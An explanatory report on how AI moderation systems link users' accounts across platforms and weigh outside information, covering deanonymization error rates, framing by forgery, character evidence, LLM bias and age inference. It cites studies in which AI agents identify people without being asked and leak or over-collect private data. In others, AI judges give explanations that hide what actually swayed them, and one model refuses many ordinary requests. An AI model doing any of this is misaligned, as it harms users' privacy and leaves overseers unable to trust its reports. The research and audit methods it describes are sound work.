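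Suppose the forum sets a stricter threshold, which lowers both error rates to 0.0005 and the TPR to 0.20. When 1 percent of members have a match, the system makes about 5 false links instead of 50, and precision rises to 80 percent. But it finds only 20 of the 100 real accounts instead of 45. How much recall a stricter threshold loses depends on the data. Raising precision from 90 to 99 percent reduced recall by about a sixth in the LinkedIn experiment, but by two thirds in the Reddit film experiment.

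Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one user in 10,000 has a match, their method finds at least 9 percent of the users who have one, at 90 percent precision. If this is right, linking could be reliable even when matches are extremely rare. But they calculated this result with the formula instead of testing a population where matches are that rare. They measured the error rates for the formula on 5,000 Reddit users with a match and 5,000 without, using versions of the method that lacked the tournament.

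At 9 percent recall, the formula gives 90 percent precision only if the system makes no more than about one false link per million users without a match. A test on 5,000 such users is too small to measure a rate that low. The method must have made no false links among them at the chosen threshold, which is encouraging but not conclusive. If the true rate were one in 2,000, a test of this size would still find no false links about 8 percent of the time, and precision would be below 2 percent. The researchers caution that their estimates vary a lot when matches are so rare.

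A platform can raise the base rate by searching only when a user has mentioned having an outside account. It can also estimate its false positive identification rate (FPIR) by taking users whose outside accounts it already knows, removing those accounts from the pool, and counting how often the system still proposes a match.

### Links that nobody asked for

An AI may link accounts even if its operator never asks it to. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents two small tables of records, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. Some tasks did not require identifying anyone, such as finding out whether customers who write reviews also spend more. On these tasks, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person 77 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 13 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for people who appeared in both tables, for example to detect fraudulent reviews, the rates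 rose to 92 and 85 percent.

An instruction to protect privacy cut the rate to 7 percent or less for both models, but sometimes made them worse at their work. When the request named a particular person, Claude 4.5 completed 45 percent of its tasks with the instruction and 99 percent without it. Wen and Li found that such instructions affect what a model states more than what it retrieves. In 37 percent of cases where a model withheld the name, it had already retrieved that name. An enforcement AI could also leave a link to an outside account out of its explanation after the link had influenced its assessment of the user. A platform therefore needs to log the AI's searches and their results, as well as its final answer.

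### Shared devices, namesakes and forgeries

Platforms often have technical evidence that outside researchers lack, such as email addresses, device identifiers and IP addresses. This evidence can be stronger than a similar writing style, but it identifies a device or an internet connection, not the person using it. Siblings may share a tablet, and hundreds of students may share a school's internet connection.

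*Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code* (2026) shows that an identifier is less reliable for matching accounts when many people share it. The study linked names and email addresses in public software projects that seemed to belong to the same programmer, and checked 2.64 million of the links against GitHub account numbers. Overall, 11.4 percent of the links joined two different accounts, but links involving an identity with 100 to 499 connections were almost always false. An enforcement AI should therefore count how many accounts use an address before treating it as evidence. If 300 students share a school's address and one is banned, a new account from the school has about a 1 in 300 chance of belonging to that student, based on the address alone.

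In the children's game case, the player may only share a name with the person who was convicted. Suppose the game company knows the player's legal name, and 200 adults in the country have that name. If the court record contains only the name, the company can't tell which of the 200 was convicted. A matching date of birth would settle the question in most cases, because there are roughly 20,000 possible dates of birth for those 200 adults. But the player's date of birth has to come from a reliable source, such as an identity check, not from what the player entered at sign-up or what an AI inferred from the chat log.

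Someone may also copy another person's profile on purpose. *On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (2015) examined 1.4 million random Twitter profiles and found that 18,662, a little over 1 percent, had at least one other profile with consistent details. The authors regard these as potential impersonation but did not investigate them all, and the figure is old. Still, if 1 percent of a forum's members have a lookalike somewhere and 1 percent have a hateful second account, lookalikes are as common as the hateful accounts the AI is looking for.

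*Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of how AI agents build profiles of people, notes that many people use the same or similar nicknames and pictures on several platforms, which makes their accounts easier to link. This habit also makes people easier to frame. Someone who wants a forum member banned could open an account elsewhere under the member's nickname, mention the member's town and job, post racial abuse, and then report one of the member's comments. A language model could write convincing posts based on the member's history. Because the forger can copy the clues the enforcement AI relies on, reading the fake account more closely may only strengthen the false match.

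Contradictions might expose a forgery or a mix-up, but language models sometimes attribute them to harmless errors. In one experiment, Wen and Li replaced details in the interviews with plausible false ones. This lowered average accuracy from 75.1 to 34.2 percent, but several models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept their original candidate. Those models were right about the person, but in an enforcement case, a wrong home town may be the only sign that the account belongs to someone else.

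### What should count as confirmation

A useful test is to ask who else could have produced the evidence. Evidence that anyone could copy is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that two accounts have the same owner.

| Evidence | Who could have produced it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Same nickname or photograph | Anyone who has seen the user's profile | Looking further |
| Similar life details, opinions or writing style | A similar person or a forger | Looking further |
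| Same device or internet connection | Anyone in the household, school or workplace | Depends on how many people use it |
| The outside account links to the user | Anyone | Very little by itself |
| The user's profile links to the outside account | The user, who may be linking to someone else | A strong lead |
| Each account links to the other and claims to be the same person | Normally the owner of both | Confirmation |
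| The user posts an agreed code from the outside account | Normally the owner of both | Confirmation |

The last two rows can still be wrong if someone has hijacked an account, so a sudden change in behaviour or a recent password reset deserves attention. The timing of the evidence also matters. An outside account that someone created two days before reporting the user is much more suspicious than one that has existed for six years.

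Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. A forger can quickly copy a nickname and a photograph from the same page, so matches on both are not independent evidence. A rare hobby mentioned in both accounts years before any dispute is stronger evidence. The AI should also list the facts that count against a match, such as the two people living on different continents, because a reviewer who sees only the similarities can't notice these differences.

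A model's confidence score should not count as confirmation, because it depends on the model and on how many of the people checked have a match. Human review helps, as when Li rejected one of seven top-rated matches, but a reviewer working from the same copied details may make the same mistake as the AI. Discord requires high confidence that the account belongs to the user, judged separately from the conduct, which at least keeps shocking posts from making a doubtful match seem stronger.

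A platform that always insisted on confirmation would miss most people who keep a separate account for abuse, because they rarely link to it from their profile. The easiest accounts to confirm would be those of careless or honest users. The platform could instead require less proof for milder steps. In the children's game, a probable match with a convicted offender could be enough for a few weeks of closer monitoring, but a ban based on the conviction should wait for confirmation.

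### Ban evasion and judgements of character

Platforms also link accounts to find banned users who return under a new name, since bans would otherwise do little to stop anyone willing to register again. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, cite figures from Reddit showing that moderators identified only 10 percent of evaders.

Researchers studied 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each made up of a banned account and a later one that moderators had traced to the same person. Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban. The paired accounts tended to edit the same pages and use similar words. The researchers trained a fairly simple statistical model on such patterns, leaving out usernames because evaders can easily change them.

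After a new account had made three edits, the model distinguished evaders from ordinary newcomers with an AUC of 0.85. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen evader a higher score than a randomly chosen non-evader, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. When moderators banned the new account, the model distinguished evaders from other rule-breakers with an AUC of 0.90. When an account was known to belong to an evader, the model almost always ranked the right banned account first among the candidates.

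AUC does not depend on how common evaders are, so it does not show what share of the flagged accounts would be innocent. The early-detection test had about 57 ordinary accounts for each evader, and a busy site could have far more. The data also include only evaders whom moderators eventually caught, so the most careful ones may be missing. About a third of those caught had lasted longer than they did under their previous account, often by swearing less and choosing a less similar username.

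Niverthi and colleagues used only behaviour on Wikipedia, partly because people in the same location can share an IP address. Ban evasion is very different from the forum case because both accounts acted in the enforced context and returning after a ban is itself a violation. The platform therefore doesn't need to decide what someone's writing elsewhere reveals about them. It can also limit the search to accounts it has banned and compare them using its own logs.

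A newcomer who shares a banned editor's interests and internet connection could be mistaken for that editor and lose an account without having done anything wrong. The platform should therefore demand stronger proof of the link between the two accounts when it is the only reason to act than when the new account has also broken a rule. If the new account has broken a rule, moderators can act on that violation and use the link only to decide the penalty.

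A platform may allow account linking to catch ban evaders, but that does not justify using it to judge people's character. If the forum AI shows that a member is someone the forum banned last month, it has found a breach of the forum's own rules. Evidence that the member posts racial abuse on another site does not establish such a breach, so the AI still has to show that the comment on the forum broke a rule.

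## Judging what the information adds: accuracy, inference and prejudice

Suppose the forum member admits to owning the account that posts racial abuse, so the link is certain. The enforcement AI still has to decide whether the comment on the forum broke a rule. A true fact about the author can improve or distort that decision.

### Meaning and character

Outside information sometimes explains what a post means. *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) gives the example of a comment that reports an accident and adds that women can't drive. A woman who wrote this about herself was probably making fun of herself, but the comment looks more like an insult if a man wrote it. In the forum case, suppose the comment complains about "weekend visitors", and the member's other account regularly uses that phrase as a code name for immigrants.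 The AI can then use the other account's posts to interpret the comment, and can cite the posts it relied on.

If the other account is abusive but never uses the phrase, it only suggests what sort of person wrote the comment. This evidence is useful, but less so than it seems. Suppose 10 percent of ambiguous comments like this one are veiled slurs, and people who write them are four times as likely to have a racist account elsewhere as people who write the innocent ones. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, finding such an account raises the odds that this comment is a slur from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31 percent. The comment is still more likely to be innocent.

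### What an author's history adds

Researchers have tested whether information about a post's author helps software detect abuse. Most of the tests used older, simpler models than today's enforcement AIs, and took the author's history from the same service as the post. A history from another site, with different norms, may help less.

Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, mapped who followed whom among the users who wrote 16,202 tweets, and gave a classifier each user's position in that network. Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, added each user's 20 latest tweets instead. Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments*, used comments from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard and added the share of each user's other comments that moderators had left online.

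The table gives their results. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), shown here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Study | Task | Measure | Without history or network | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, 2019 | Sort tweets into racist, sexist or neither | F1 | 83.8 | 87.6 |
| Chaudhry and Lease | Find sexist tweets by authors who are also in the training data | F1 | 70.7 | 81.9 |
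| Chaudhry and Lease | Find sexist tweets by new authors | F1 | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Chaudhry and Lease | Find hateful tweets by new authors, in a second dataset | F1 | 31.0 | 30.3 |
| Krejca and colleagues | Predict which comments moderators deleted | AUC | 0.777 | 0.809 |

The largest gain comes from a test in which the model had already seen tweets by the same people. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), two users wrote 65 percent of the hate speech in this dataset, so a model could score well by learning to recognise them. When Chaudhry and Lease tested on new authors, the gain fell from 11 points to 3, and on the second dataset it disappeared. Some of the 20 tweets may also have been newer than the tweet being judged, which would give the model an advantage a live system lacks.

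One example is a tweet that asked when a certain woman was ever "good" and explained women's lower pay by supply and demand. The same user had also tweeted "#FeminismIsAwful", and with such tweets available, the model's accuracy on this user rose from 53 to 87 percent. The hashtag makes a sexist reading of the first tweet more plausible, but the model may simply have learned to treat anything this user writes as more likely to be sexist.

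The network study has the same ambiguity. Its classifier recognised one tweet as sexist only after the researchers added the author's network. The tweet called somebody's response "pretty terrifying", which is not sexist by itself, but the people who labelled it had taken the surrounding discussion into account. The researchers suggest that the network substituted for that discussion. An enforcement AI can usually read the discussion itself. *VASTU* (2026) found that showing models the comment being replied to improved their predictions more consistently than describing the community did, although the task was to recognise comments a community values, not violations.

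In the newspaper study, the article's title helped more than the user's record. Adding the title to the comment raised the AUC from 0.728 to 0.772. The best model that also used the record reached 0.809, though its design differed in other ways too. GPT-3.5, the only large language model in the study, gained almost nothing from the record, but it is now very old. The test is also partly circular, because if Der Standard's moderators were stricter with people whose comments they had deleted before, a model could predict their decisions better by copying that strictness, even where it was unfair.

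Personal traits seem to add much less than conduct. The 2021 review by Mishra and colleagues cites an experiment in which adding the author's gender raised F1 from 73.89 to 73.93. They warn that relying on gender or race can lead a model to treat everything one group writes as abusive. That risk is hard to justify for a gain of 0.04 points.

A user's history is most useful when the violation is a pattern of behavior. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) looked at the other tweets from Twitter accounts where researchers had examined one harmless tweet. Scams made up 23.2 percent of these other tweets for accounts that Twitter later suspended, compared with 0.2 percent for accounts that stayed up. A moderator who saw only the harmless tweet could not have identified the scammers.

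### Predicting what someone will do next

An enforcement AI might also use a person's past to predict future violations. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (2015) used commenters' early posts on news and games sites to predict whom moderators would later ban. Its classifier had an average AUC of 0.87, and a classifier trained on one site worked fairly well on the others. So troublemakers on different sites behave in similar ways, but this doesn't show that a person who causes trouble on one site will do so on another.

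The evidence is mixed on whether people who are abusive in one community will be abusive in another. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) found that members of political communities on Reddit were more or less toxic depending on where they posted. A moderator who learned that a newcomer was abusive in another community could therefore be wrong to expect the same behaviour in their own.

*Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, the study of Reddit users who joined fringe sites, gives stronger support for considering what users do elsewhere. The toxicity of their Reddit posts rose by a net 20 to 41 percent, depending on the community, relative to similar users who stayed only on Reddit. But these figures are based on average scores from an automatic toxicity detector, so they do not show that any particular comment broke a rule.

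Predictions also have to allow for change. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, found that after a temporary block on Wikipedia, some users followed the rules, some broke them again and others left. What they did was related to whether they thought the block was fair. Chaudhry and Lease worry that a reformed user might never escape the profile a model has learned, and suggest giving old posts less weight or ignoring them after a set time.

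### Why courts limit evidence of character

Courts have dealt with this problem for centuries. Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars prosecutors from using a defendant's past acts to argue that he has a bad character and therefore probably committed this crime. The Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *Michelson v. United States* (1948). The Court considered character relevant but feared that it would "weigh too much with the jury". Jurors may overestimate how well the past predicts the present. They may also convict someone they consider dangerous even if they doubt that he committed this crime.

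Experiments with mock jurors support these fears. In a 1985 study by Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks, participants were most likely to convict when the defendant had an earlier conviction for the same crime, even though the judge had told them to use the record only to assess the defendant's honesty. In a British simulation from 2000, Sally Lloyd-Bostock found that a previous conviction for indecently assaulting a child was especially damaging to the defendant, whatever the current charge. In the children's game, a reviewer who has read the player's court record could similarly mistake an ordinary offer of help for grooming.

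Bias can also begin early. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) cites research suggesting that jurors form a first impression when they learn about the defendant's background and then look for ways to confirm it.

Rule 404 still allows past acts as evidence of something other than character, such as intent, a plan or the offender's identity. This is close to the distinction between a post that explains a code word and a post that shows its author to be a racist. American law also makes an exception in Rule 414, under which a court may admit evidence that a defendant accused of child molestation has molested a child before. But the exception requires an accusation of a new offence, and there is none in the children's game.

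Supporters of using a person's record can reply that an enforcement AI differs from a jury because a company can measure how often users with a given history break its rules and design its system accordingly. Jurors decide one case and never learn how much weight a record deserves. This is a good argument for a statistical model trained and tested on such data. A language model that reads about a user's past and gives an opinion has no fixed weight for that past, so it may be as easily swayed as a juror.

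### How irrelevant facts affect language models

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of this kind. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's wealth or the judge's age, and asked 16 models to set the sentence. On average, the change altered the sentence in more than 15 percent of cases. Some of these differences may have been random, because a model can give different answers to the same question. But the researchers' statistical tests showed systematic bias in 14 of the 15 models they ran at the least random setting, and the defendant's wealth made a significant difference in 10 of 13. Larger and newer models were no fairer. However, most of the models were small or mid-sized, and the researchers did not test the effect of earlier convictions.

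*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) reported less consistent results. In a case of theft from patients, one model sentenced a doctor to about a year more than a receptionist, while three others gave the two defendants sentences within about three months of each other. In a discrimination case, all five models awarded employees more when the employer was a prestigious company, from 1.6 to 3 times as much. Liu's benchmark for people is 3 times as much, so most of the models showed a smaller effect than people do. But the models may have assumed that a prestigious company is also richer, and Liu ran each version only about ten times.

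An earlier verdict can be particularly hard to ignore. Duricic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to rate texts, sometimes including a score from a previous attempt among the background details. Seven models shifted their ratings towards that score. In a classification task with known answers, a wrong earlier label turned 10.18 percent of the models' correct judgements into errors. An enforcement AI that learns that another platform banned a user has likewise read somebody else's verdict before reaching its own.

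Bias can run in an unexpected direction. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the outcomes and the facts of past cases pushed models' decisions in opposite directions. Those cases concerned other people, but something similar could happen with one person's history. After reading a page of racial abuse by a user, an AI might find the same user's forum comment suspicious because of who wrote it, or mild by comparison.

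Even trivial information about a user can change a model's answers. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes an assistant that had stored a user's fondness for lively gatherings at home. When the user asked for help with a moody cat, words about reunions and company became much more likely in the answer. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested how well 15 models understood emotions after they were given user profiles. The profiles significantly changed the results of 11 models, nearly always for the worse, though they should have made no difference. Answers changed more often for disadvantaged users, but models that reasoned before answering were less biased.

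None of these experiments tests the forum case, in which a model would judge the same borderline comment with and without the author's posts from another site. They give good reason to expect an effect, but no basis for predicting its size. Companies can run that comparison on their own systems, and should do so before assuming that more information improves decisions.

### How accurate are inferred facts?

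A conviction has been established by a court, but an enforcement AI's inference about a user's age or income may be wrong even if the AI has identified the right person.

The best-known study of such inferences is *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues. As *SPARC* (2026) describes it, they used 520 real Reddit profiles that people had labelled with eight attributes, including age, location and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. However, the labels were people's judgements from the posts, which the users had not confirmed. If eight guesses each have an 85 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, all eight will be right only 27 percent of the time.

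Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested newer models on short answers to an exam question about happiness, written by three students aged 17, 28 and 45. When six models had to match the answers to the three ages, Claude Fable 5 was right 94 percent of the time, but three models did about as well as guessing. When the models had to estimate the ages without options, even the best came within three years of the 17-year-old's age only a third of the time. For five of the six models, high-confidence answers were no more likely to be right than others.

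Lee deliberately chose texts that defied stereotypes. The teenager wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Three texts cannot establish a general error rate, and a platform usually has far more writing from each user. But the mistakes suggest that some models treat formal writing as a sign of maturity. In a children's game, such a model could mistake a bookish twelve-year-old for an adult pretending to be a child.

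Abusive writing may be even harder to interpret. In *Too good to be true?*, van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill (2020) used such writing to predict the writers' age, with an error margin of 10 years, and their gender, correctly in 70 percent of cases. Those results came from older methods, but the researchers advised caution in using such profiles to assess threats, where a mistake could be serious.

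Guesses about health are a further problem because a platform seldom learns whether they were right. Staab and colleagues' eight attributes did not include health. A system that concludes from someone's posts that they have a drinking problem may never be corrected, since the user has no reason to volunteer a medical history. A developer can at least let the system decline to guess. *GraphProfiler* (2026), which studied inferences about age, income and other traits, told its models to answer "Unknown" when the texts did not support a conclusion and not to rely on stereotypes.

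### Age estimation in practice

Platforms use age more openly than any other inferred fact. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the time of day the person uses it and the age of the account. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age as a signal.

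If the system wrongly classifies an adult as a minor, the account stays open but switches to a version for teenagers, which limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and some other material. The adult can correct the error by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. After that, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age.

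OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the system makes mistakes but gives no error rate there. Even a low rate could affect many people. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its system detects 90 percent of the minors but mistakes 5 percent of the adults for minors. It would place 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults in the teenage version, so one in three people there would be an adult.

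Correcting a wrong age estimate has drawbacks too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes a user who would rather delete the account than send a selfie. Persona also checks ages for Roblox and Reddit, and Discord has experimented with it, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*. Biometric Update criticises OpenAI for not plainly telling users that the selfie is a biometric check. Age checks also put personal data at risk. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had used to review age appeals.

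In August 2025 YouTube began estimating American users' ages from what they searched for, what they watched and how long they had held their accounts. If it mistakes an adult for a minor, that person loses access to age-restricted videos until they provide a credit card, selfie or identity document. In February 2026 Discord announced a model that would infer age from account and activity patterns, with a face scan or identity document as the fallback.

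Roblox estimates users' ages mainly from their faces. Since January 2026, users who want to chat have had to pass a facial age check, which places them in an age group and limits whom they can talk to. Roblox has reported an average error of 1.4 years for people under 18. That is much more precise than guessing from a few sentences, but an error of that size still puts some twelve-year-olds in the group for ages 13 to 15. Users can correct their group with an identity document or through a parent. Mistakes can harm other users as well as the person misjudged, because an adult whom the check takes for a teenager gains access to teenagers.

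### Protecting users and punishing them

Age estimation suggests a simple rule that a system may use inferred facts to protect a user but not to punish one. There is a good case for it. Sending an adult to the teenage version of ChatGPT does not accuse them of anything, and they can reverse it with a selfie. Someone banned over an inferred trait can lose friends or income for something they never did. A company that made no inferences would also have to rely on the ages children enter, and many children lie.

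But the same inference can easily do both. If a game bans children under 13 and its AI concludes that a player is eleven, closing the account protects the player but also punishes them. Measures that protect one user often restrict another, as when a game stops a player from chatting with children because it has inferred that the player is an adult. Protection can also be unwelcome. If an adult writes about abuse they suffered, a system may restrict the conversation because it wrongly infers that they are a teenager or too fragile to discuss the subject.

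How certain an AI must be before it acts on an inference should depend more on what the user loses if the inference is wrong, and how easily they can correct it, than on whether the company calls the measure protective. Temporarily limiting graphic content requires less certainty than closing an account. If an AI suspects that a player is eleven, the game could pause chat and ask for proof of age before closing the account. If the proof shows that the player is an adult, the game should restore chat and delete the inference, so that the AI does not later treat an adult who "writes like a child" as a possible groomer.

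## Keeping excluded information away from the AI

If a company decides that some outside information should not count, the easiest way to exclude it is to write "ignore what the user did on other sites" into the AI's instructions. The AI may still read the information, and the company then relies on the AI to judge as if it had not. Experiments suggest that language models often fail to do this and rarely show any sign that they failed.

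### Why an instruction to ignore a fact is a weak safeguard

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this kind of warning twice. In the first test, GPT-4.1 rated a summary from 0 to 5, sometimes with a low score from an earlier attempt included among the background details. The earlier score lowered the model's rating by 0.43 points, and by 0.46 points when the instructions said such details must not influence the rating. Asking the model to reason through each criterion separately increased the drop to 0.63 points.

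The warning worked better in the second test, where GPT-4.1 classified messages under a company's content rules. A wrong earlier label turned about 10 percent of the model's correct judgements into errors without the warning, and 4.3 percent with it. A warning is therefore worth adding, but its success on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another. If 100,000 cases that the model would otherwise judge correctly each came with a wrong verdict from another platform, an error rate of 4.3 percent would still mean 4,300 wrong decisions.

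A model's explanation is a poor guide to whether it obeyed an instruction to ignore something. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and attached invented labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. When the texts were creative writing, swapping the dates shifted the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points, and GPT-4o's rate by 16. Neither model ever mentioned the dates in its reasons. Both models are old, but *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which removing a word changes a model's output even though the model judges that it wouldn't. So a company can't find out by asking its AI whether it ignored the racist posts.

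Adding a correction to the file has a similar weakness. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave models short texts that placed a meeting on Thursday and then corrected the day to Monday. In eight of nine models, the odds of naming Thursday instead of Monday were about 2 to 10 times as high as when Thursday was the day of a different event. If an enforcement AI's file links a member to a racist account and the link turns out to be false, it is safer to delete the link than to add a note that it is false.

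There is also good evidence that models can resist irrelevant material. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models decisions with explicit rules, such as whether to refinance a mortgage for someone with a credit score of 672 when the minimum was 680. Adding a moving story of hardship changed approval rates by only 0.1 percentage points on average, and the models did about as well when they weren't told to ignore the story. Jurors do worse in comparable research. A review of 48 studies found that inadmissible evidence influenced jurors even after a judge told them to disregard it.

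These results probably differ because the mortgage rule leaves little to interpret. A credit score is either high enough or not, and the researchers wrote the stories to be irrelevant to it. Deciding whether a heated comment is a veiled slur takes judgement, and the commenter's racist posts are somewhat relevant to that decision. A company can therefore make its AI harder to sway by writing specific rules, but many cases where outside information is tempting will still need judgement.

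Researchers have also tried to suppress unwanted information inside the model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that instructions against bias stopped working when hiring tasks included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent between groups. Suppressing the model's internal representations of race and gender brought the gap below 2.5 percent. But outside facts vary from case to case, and a fact that nobody anticipated is harder to suppress. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that an intervention that reduced the effect of irrelevant text also removed 45 to 87 percent of the benefit of useful text.

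### What the benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks test whether AI agents respect contextual integrity. An early one, *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), turned 493 privacy norms into short stories and then into tasks for an agent with tools such as email and a calendar. In one task, an agent writing to John's manager has seen in John's calendar that he is talking to other employers. GPT-4 did well when asked whether sharing such facts was acceptable. But when carrying out the tasks, it leaked information in 26 percent of cases, and Llama 3 70B did so in 39 percent, even with an instruction to protect privacy.

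*Capable but Careless* introduced AgentCIBench in June 2026. The benchmark tests agents on 117 everyday requests in a simulated workspace of six apps, and specifies what the agent must share and what it must leave out for each request. For example, an agent that sends a colleague a list of office supplies should leave out the personal shopping listed beside it. The requests test whether agents include items stored next to the relevant ones, share too much when a request is vague, or send people things meant for someone else.

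Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 percent, though both completed most of their tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8 percent, partly because it refused 41.9 percent of the requests. Among those it attempted, it leaked in 32.4 percent. The researchers selected scenarios that had made other models leak, so the rates are better for comparing agents than for predicting leaks in ordinary use.

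Newer models still leak information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks, also selected for difficulty. Leak rates ranged from 32.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Claude Opus 5 attempted every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose to 46 percent, so one clean run is weak evidence that an agent is safe. In one example, GPT-6 Astra read a job candidate's background check and passed it to the hiring manager, who did not need it. Agents leaked personal preferences about five times as often as credit card details, which is a bad sign for enforcement because most outside information about a user looks like ordinary conversation.

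All three benchmarks measure what an agent discloses, so an enforcement AI could get a perfect score on them while misusing outside information. In the forum case, it could ban the member because of the excluded racist posts but leak nothing, by quoting only the forum comment in its explanation. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses a better measure for enforcement. It removes one piece of information, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the answer changes. Companies can use the same comparison to audit their own systems.

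In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured what data agents collect, which is an earlier step. In each of 1,182 cases, the agent could fetch more data than its task required. Some cases tested whether agents would open files whose names included a warning not to read them. Each of the ten agents collected personal data it did not need, in 7 to 52 percent of cases. Agents that completed more tasks tended to collect more unnecessary data.

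Instructions prevented only a small part of this collection. In *Capable but Careless*, by contrast, three kinds of privacy instruction cut leaks from 52 percent of attempted tasks to between 16 and 19 percent. Instructions seem better at limiting what an agent reveals than what it takes in, as Wen and Li also found for deanonymization, so controlling what reaches the AI is safer.

### Limiting tools and data sources

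The simplest control is to give the deciding AI no web search and no access to other services. An AI that judges forum comments can work from the reported comment, the discussion around it and the forum's rules. Without search or outside access, it can't look up the member's other accounts, even if its instructions are badly written or it misunderstands them.

The company also has to limit what the remaining tools return. In one type of case, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a tool that could return either two laboratory results or a patient's full record, and tested whether the agents would request the full record. A forum's "get user" function might return a member's email address, location and linked accounts along with the date they joined. Engineers can replace it with one that returns only the date.

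Without the excluded information, the AI will miss some violations and misread some jokes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that giving an AI judge the source material it needed raised its recall by 32 percentage points, while instructions mainly reduced false alarms. An AI that never sees the member's other posts can't learn that "weekend visitors" is a code name for immigrants. A forum can prevent some of these errors by giving the AI a general glossary of coded slurs, which doesn't require looking anyone up.

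Limiting the AI's tools doesn't stop other people from bringing in outside information. A member who reports a comment may attach a screenshot from another site or write that "everyone knows" its author is a racist. The company can ask reporters to choose a rule and point to a post, and it can keep their remarks for an investigator.

### Labelling evidence with its origin

Each item in a case file should carry a label with its source, its date and how the company obtained it. A label might read "posted on another site; account linked by nickname only; unconfirmed". Without a label, a screenshot in a report can look like evidence from the forum itself. The software that fetches an item can record most of this automatically, which is more reliable than asking an AI to work out the origin later.

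Labels can also introduce bias. Marioriyad and colleagues found that models preferred a text labelled as an expert's work to the same text labelled as human, AI or unknown, and almost never mentioned this in their reasons. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale in which agreement with identical text fell from 95 to 15 percent when the stated source changed. An enforcement AI might therefore trust a false accusation more because it is labelled "police report".

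The effect of a label varies. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models relied on false legal sources that looked authoritative, and other research in which AI judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. So a company shouldn't assume that the label "unconfirmed" will make its AI give an item the right weight. Labels are most useful to people who review the file and to software that decides which items the AI may see.

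### Filtering by fixed rules

*Privacy Conductor*, from October 2026, describes software of this kind for a medical clinic. When a nurse asks an AI assistant about a patient, a gate outside the AI checks every relevant document before the assistant can read it. The decision depends on the nurse's role, setting and assigned patients, and on whom the document concerns, how sensitive it is and which roles may receive it. The gate blocks any document the policy doesn't expressly allow. It doesn't read the nurse's question, so the question's wording can't change the result.

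The researchers tested every combination of 24 users and 105 invented documents. The gate made the decision its policy required in all 2,520 cases, as expected of fixed rules. Labelling the documents was less reliable. Language models labelling them in place of a person chose the right level of sensitivity for 78 to 86 percent of documents, but their lists of who could receive a document matched the original for only 23 to 80 percent, depending on the model. Labelling the same documents five times changed between 13 and 124 of the gate's decisions, and a majority vote among the five did not solve the problem.

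These error rates depend on one person's labels, and another person might have disagreed with some of them. The changes between repeated attempts don't depend on those labels. *Privacy Conductor* concludes that models can describe what a document contains, but that accountable people should decide who receives it. A forum's staff could allow posts from the reported discussion and the member's earlier forum posts, and refuse material from other sites unless the member's profile links to it. The gate could apply these rules using only the origin labels.

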